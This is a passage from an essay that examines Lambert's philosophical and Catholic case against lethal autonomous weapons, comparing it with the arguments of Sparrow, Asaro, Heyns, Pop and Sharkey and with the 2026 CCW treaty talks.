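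Taken literally, the principle would rule out every weapon, because weapons diminish the people they are used against. Lambert accepts legitimate defence, so he must be thinking mainly of what a weapon does to the people who use it. He therefore needs to explain what makes them human, and he describes four features, without claiming that the list is complete.

Lambert draws on Karol Wojtyła, the philosopher who became Pope John Paul II, who held that people reveal who they are in their conscious and voluntary acts. Lambert argues that this is lost when a weapon can do things nobody specified. If a government announces a military strike and its autonomous aircraft attacks a bus, the attack doesn't correspond to anyone's decision. This argument fits badly with what he says about responsibility. If the use of lethal autonomous weapons is "no longer a human action", it is unclear what the commander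 has to answer for. Lambert could reply that the commander is responsible for choosing to launch an aircraft that could act in ways nobody had specified, even though the killing itself expresses nobody's judgment.

Lambert quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only human beings can take responsibility for what they do. Hiding behind a machine is therefore wrong in itself, as well as dangerous, because decision-makers who do it disown part of being a person, even if an investigator later finds them out.

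Lambert also holds that people are made for fraternal relationships, drawing on Levinas, for whom meeting another person's face breaks our self-absorption. On this view, mere indifference can be violence. A weapon that attacks by itself removes the meeting, but so does long-range artillery, which Lambert does not propose to ban. His argument is stronger for the period after a war. Peace depends on trust, which people build face to face, and an army that leaves robots to watch a defeated country has not really withdrawn.

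Finally, people are capable of compassion and forgiveness. Ricœur placed forgiveness in an "economy of gift", in which people give more than anyone is owed, whereas justice is based on equivalence. Lambert concludes that neither a law nor an algorithm can capture forgiveness. For example, a soldier who has an enemy in his sights might see him reading a letter and decide not to shoot. The enemy is a lawful target, so a machine that obeyed IHL perfectly could kill him. Archbishop Tomasi said in 2014 that studies of soldiers' experiences support the idea of an innate aversion to killing, which can appear in moments like this. Lambert calls such gestures modest but real barriers to violence, and he had them in mind when he described the well-trained soldier as a "fuse". An army that replaced its soldiers with robots would lose these barriers on its side.

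A programmer could tell the weapon to spare anyone who poses no immediate threat. Lambert would say that detecting a sign is not empathy, which requires imagining what the other person feels. The man with the letter would survive either way, but he could later learn that an enemy had chosen to let him live only if a human had made the decision. Lambert's hopes for reconciliation depend on such experiences. He does not show how common they are, or whether they outweigh the cruelty that soldiers can also commit.

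### Whose dignity?

Lambert explicitly declines to base his case on the argument, made by many opponents of LAWS, that being killed by a machine violates the victim's dignity. He says that a low-flying aircraft dropping napalm respects human dignity just as little as an attack by innovative LAWS. For him, delegation is wrong because it empties the human act of its content while the people who began the act refuse responsibility for it. In 2022 he wrote about the victor's dignity, arguing that people who win a war by renouncing their humanity have lost part of what makes human beings great.

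This position avoids a common objection. Leveringhaus doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in any unique way, because someone who programs one to kill civilians wrongs them just as a bomber who deliberately targets them does. Lambert can agree, but his argument then depends on a disputed view of what makes killing permissible. Leveringhaus contrasts a tradition derived from Thomas Aquinas, in which permissibility depends on the killer's intentions, with one in which it depends on whether the target is liable to attack. Lambert's argument belongs to the first tradition. A philosopher who considers only the target can reply that if an enemy soldier was liable to attack, the emptiness of the act that killed him did not wrong him. It is also odd to say that the special wrong in a killing is the damage to the killer's humanity.

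Elsewhere in the Caritas report, Lambert writes that for a machine a human person is "only a number", interchangeable with others, and he calls this reduction inhuman. The person reduced to a number is the one the machine may kill, so this argument does concern the victim's dignity. It need not contradict the passage about napalm, where Lambert says only that napalm is no better, not that LAWS respect their victims. But if both weapons offend the victim's dignity, the remark about numbers cannot explain why LAWS in particular deserve a ban. Staff officers also treat people as numbers when they estimate civilian deaths before an air raid.

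A machine has no attitude towards anyone, so it cannot despise the people it counts. If anyone reduces the bus passengers to numbers, the commander does, by accepting a weapon that will process them as numbers. Lambert leaves room for this reading when he says that it is inhuman to "enter into this reduction", which only people can do.

He also quotes the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy, who says that whoever makes a decision about a person must justify it in light of that person's situation. Lambert could have gone further and argued that the passengers' relatives are owed an explanation from someone who considered whether to fire on that bus, and that no such person exists. This argument would connect responsibility with the victim's dignity. It would also distinguish LAWS from napalm, because relatives can at least ask the pilot why he dropped it.

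## How his case differs from that of secular campaigners

Most of the organised opposition to LAWS is secular. It centres on Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found in 2012. Lambert wants much the same treaty as these campaigners, but he would not accept all their reasons for it.

The Holy See and the campaign have worked together for years. In a volume co-edited with Saldi, de La Rochefoucauld writes that the Holy See's Geneva mission joined the campaign, the ICRC and some partner states in proposing a strong mandate to negotiate a ban. The campaign hosts the volume on its website and describes it as a collection of the Holy See's UN statements on killer robots. Lambert himself cites Peter Asaro, an American philosopher and prominent secular opponent of these weapons. In a footnote to his complaint that people have lost confidence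 in human beings, Lambert quotes Asaro's remark that automating human judgment in the courts "would be to dehumanize justice".

### Absent or hidden responsibility

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument for a responsibility gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle in just war theory that people can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks who could be held responsible.

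The programmers may have warned that the system could choose the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less its behavior reflects their design. The commander's orders no longer determine what it attacks. Blaming the machine makes sense only if someone could punish it, and Sparrow thinks no one can punish a thing that cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear the blame. Since he finds nobody who can justly be held responsible, he concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

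Lambert would reject Sparrow's argument that the machine's own choices come between the commander and the deaths. He thinks a set of circuits makes no choices of that kind, so the commander remains responsible, however well he hides his responsibility. The commander may not have foreseen the attack, but he knew that the weapon could learn unacceptable conduct, so releasing it was already irresponsible.

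If a state passed a law making a named general answerable for every death its autonomous weapons cause, Sparrow would think it unfair to punish the general for something he could not control, so the law would not close the responsibility gap. Lambert would see the law as confirming a responsibility the general already had, and would worry mainly about whether the courts enforced it.

Lambert's version has the advantage of giving the general no excuse, whereas a defence lawyer could use Sparrow's argument. But Lambert's version depends more on the facts, because concealment becomes less of a problem as courts get better at finding the culprits. If Sparrow is right, the responsibility gap exists even where courts are honest and competent. The two philosophers worry about much the same machine, since the gap is most plausible for a weapon whose conduct nobody could foresee, which is close to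 what Lambert means by an innovative weapon.

### The victim and the act

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro argued that killing is arbitrary unless a person has judged it legitimate in the particular case, and that people therefore have a duty not to delegate that judgment to an automated process. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, focused more on what happens to the victim, saying that "death by algorithm" treats people like pests. Human Rights Watch also says that letting machines make life-or-death decisions conflicts with human dignity.

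Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, objected in 2018 on the ICRC's law and policy blog that none of these claims explains how an autonomous weapon violates dignity. If dignity is the worth people have because they can make their own choices, then any weapon that kills them is incompatible with it, and a remote-controlled missile is no better than a robot. If dignity is instead the high rank of human beings above other things, a robot that kills someone might insult that rank, but so would a bacterium that kills someone. Pop advised people to stop using the word "dignity" in this debate until they agree on what it means.

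Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, reached a milder conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2019). She accepts that autonomous weapons are against human dignity in several senses, but says that other weapons and technologies are too, and that the concept is ambiguous. She therefore thinks opponents should not rely on dignity alone, but should also argue from the weapons' difficulty in complying with international humanitarian law and their effects on global stability.

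Lambert had already encountered this objection in 2017. The Caritas report mentions critics who reply that high-altitude bombing and long-range chemical or nuclear attacks are equally unworthy. Because Lambert bases his case on the human act, he avoids Sharkey's objection about victims, except where he says that a machine reduces people to numbers.

But Sharkey's question also applies to the act. A soldier who buries an anti-personnel mine does not decide whom it will kill, and it may go off years after the war has ended. So LAWS are not unique on Lambert's account either, as his own comparison of them with mines suggests.

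If every weapon violates dignity, dignity gives no reason to ban one weapon rather than another. This objection weakens Lambert's argument less than Heyns's, because Lambert's complaint applies only to the fairly small group of weapons that attack without anyone having decided on the particular attack. Most states have already banned one such weapon, the anti-personnel mine, by treaty. The Holy See (2025) called in a single statement in New York for an end to landmines and cluster munitions and for a binding instrument prohibiting LAWS by 2026.

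Lambert has more trouble answering the objection that dignity is ambiguous. His four features of the person give the term some content, but he admits that it is "often undefined" when he proposes it as common ground for states.

Because Lambert locates the wrong in the act rather than in what happens to the victim, he can also criticise some killings that a person has formally approved. He writes that soldiers "should never simply be executors" and must morally adhere to the orders they carry out. An officer who approves every target a computer proposes after looking at each for a few seconds would satisfy a law that required only human approval, but Lambert could say that the officer's act is almost as empty as if the machine had fired by itself. Asaro could object too, because he requires a real judgment about each case, and in this respect he is closer to Lambert than Heyns is. A reader's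 comment below Pop's post similarly argues, without appealing to religion, that people who leave the decision to kill to a program renounce their own dignity.

### What each side would ban

The campaign wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, proposes that states ban weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, ban those that target people, and require meaningful human control over all others. The second ban responds to what the campaign calls "digital dehumanisation", in which machines process people as data. Stop Killer Robots has complained that the CCW talks neglected the ethical problem of weapons "designed to target people".

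Lambert's ban on innovative weapons depends on what people know about the machine and what they control, whatever its target. The Holy See proposed a different approach in November 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it wants a moratorium on all LAWS and a specific prohibition on those that target human beings or can be expected to kill or injure people by accident. The table applies the three proposals to four weapons, using the narrow sense of Lambert's ban and leaving out the temporary moratorium.

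| Weapon | Lambert | The campaign | The Holy See in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition with a frozen recogniser that hunts tanks | No ban | Regulate | Ban if accidental casualties are likely |
| The same munition, trained to hunt soldiers | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Swarm that learns unsupervised and attacks people | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Interceptor that learns unsupervised and fires only at unmanned drones | Ban | Ban if people cannot meaningfully control it | Ban if accidental casualties are likely |

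A munition that targets soldiers is the most awkward case for Lambert, because it violates his rule about vital decisions but falls outside his narrow ban. The campaign's rule covers it, but has trouble with a munition that targets tanks, because a tank's crew will die whether or not the weapon was designed to recognise them. The Holy See's clause on accidental casualties is very broad. It holds autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than the law applies to other weapons, since the rule of proportionality allows some foreseeable civilian deaths.

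The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Lambert could adopt both prohibitions without giving up any of his principles, and doing so would close the largest gap in his ban.

### Law and reconciliation

Secular campaigners also want more than compliance with existing law. In a joint statement in August 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). Their remedy was still a legal one, a new treaty. Lambert supports new law but also asks whether a weapon makes it harder for enemies to live together afterwards.

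If one side loses only machines, Lambert expects the other to seek revenge through terrorism or guerrilla warfare, and to hide its military sites near hospitals and homes. He also does not believe in a clean war between two robot armies, because each side would look for the other's weak point, which is always human life. A secular campaigner could accept all of this part of his case. But Lambert acknowledges that remotely piloted drones also spare the attacker's soldiers, so the prediction gives no reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular.

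Lambert's concern for reconciliation makes more difference once the fighting has stopped. If a victorious army went home and left unarmed, autonomous drones to watch a defeated town, the campaign's treaty would not apply to them because they attack nobody. Lambert would still object that the army had not really withdrawn. He recalls the soldiers who fraternised with their enemies in the First World War, and worries that armies could build the ban on such contact into an augmented soldier's equipment. This concern would be hard to put into a weapons treaty, since no inspector could measure whether a patrol left room for forgiveness. It better suits an army's plans for a ceasefire or an occupation.

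### How much depends on religion

Lambert quotes popes and bishops, explains mercy through a biblical Hebrew word connected with the womb, and calls the body "a precious gift". But he says he bases his ethics on a "philosophical anthropology", a general account of what human beings are, and most of it requires no faith. He takes his premises about freedom and responsibility from Kant and Jonas. His religious-sounding language of brothers and sisters has a parallel in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which asks people to treat one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". An atheist can value forgiveness, or agree that fatigue helps to end battles, without believing that the body is a gift.

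Religious belief helps Lambert most with his claim that a machine can never become a morally responsible agent. Few people would say that the weapons armies now use are morally responsible. But to rule out every possible machine, Lambert needs a reason why circuits could never do what brains do. He relies on Dubarle, who credited the human mind with a "creative energy" that machines lack. Someone who believes in a spiritual soul may find that convincing, but a materialist will ask where the energy comes from. Lambert could give up the claim about all possible machines and still object to present weapons.

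He recognises that states with different cultures and philosophies will not easily agree on an ethical framework. The third part of the Caritas report therefore offers them a checklist of questions under ten headings:

- predictability and reliability
- autonomy and freedom
- individuality
- human dignity
- bodily integrity and limitations
- private life
- effects on civilians
- the capacity to relate to others
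- the limits of algorithms
- responsibility

Lambert suggests anthropological consistency as a common principle, which he has worded as compatibility with "what we define to be a human person". This wording makes the principle easier for states to accept, but it also lets each state supply its own definition.

Some of the questions in Lambert's checklist would be useful in a weapons review, because officials could find out whether a robot stays in its assigned zone or whether the army can name the person responsible for it. Others are only about whether "we" are aware of a danger, such as the fear robots cause among civilians or the bias in their programming. A government could truthfully answer yes and still deploy the weapon. Lambert does not say which answers should rule a weapon out, so the checklist can start a discussion among states that disagree, but it cannot replace the ban he wants.

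### The treaty talks up to November 2026

Diplomats have tried to agree on rules without first agreeing on why they need them. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 3 September 2026. The report contained elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript, which left open whether the instrument would be binding. ThePrint reported that an earlier draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

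Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, signed in May 2026, called for a halt to the technological arms race. On 30 October he wrote that AI must be "disarmed" and urged the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban on LAWS. The Holy See then submitted a working paper to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November. According to InfoVaticana's summary, *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See wanted an immediate moratorium during negotiations, followed by a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, much as the campaign does.

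Two of the Holy See's arguments in that paper are also Lambert's. It held that distinction and proportionality require human virtues no machine can replace, and it feared that opposing sides' algorithms might interact unexpectedly and escalate a conflict, which Lambert had warned about in 2022. The overlap does not show that he influenced the paper. The Holy See did not address whether armed defence is legitimate, though Cardinal Michael Czerny said around the same time that the pope considers just war theory outdated. If the Church came to reject that theory, Lambert would have to find another Catholic basis for allowing defensive robots.

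In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the conference for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a new binding part of the CCW. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, and by the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

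In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed during the final night. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, delegates were still considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

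The Associated Press confirmed the outcome in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, also reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the talks had produced no binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The campaign called it a "watered-down mandate".

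In 2017 Lambert thought it fairly easy to get states to reject weapons that might turn against their owners. Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, so the conference does not prove him wrong about what states think of such weapons. But if states cannot reach consensus even on the word "prohibitions", a narrow ban has little diplomatic advantage over the wider one his principles support.

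Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way, without waiting for the major military powers. The campaign has also welcomed talks under the UN General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a decision. A treaty made either way would bind only the states that joined it, and they would still have to defend themselves against swarms belonging to states that did not.
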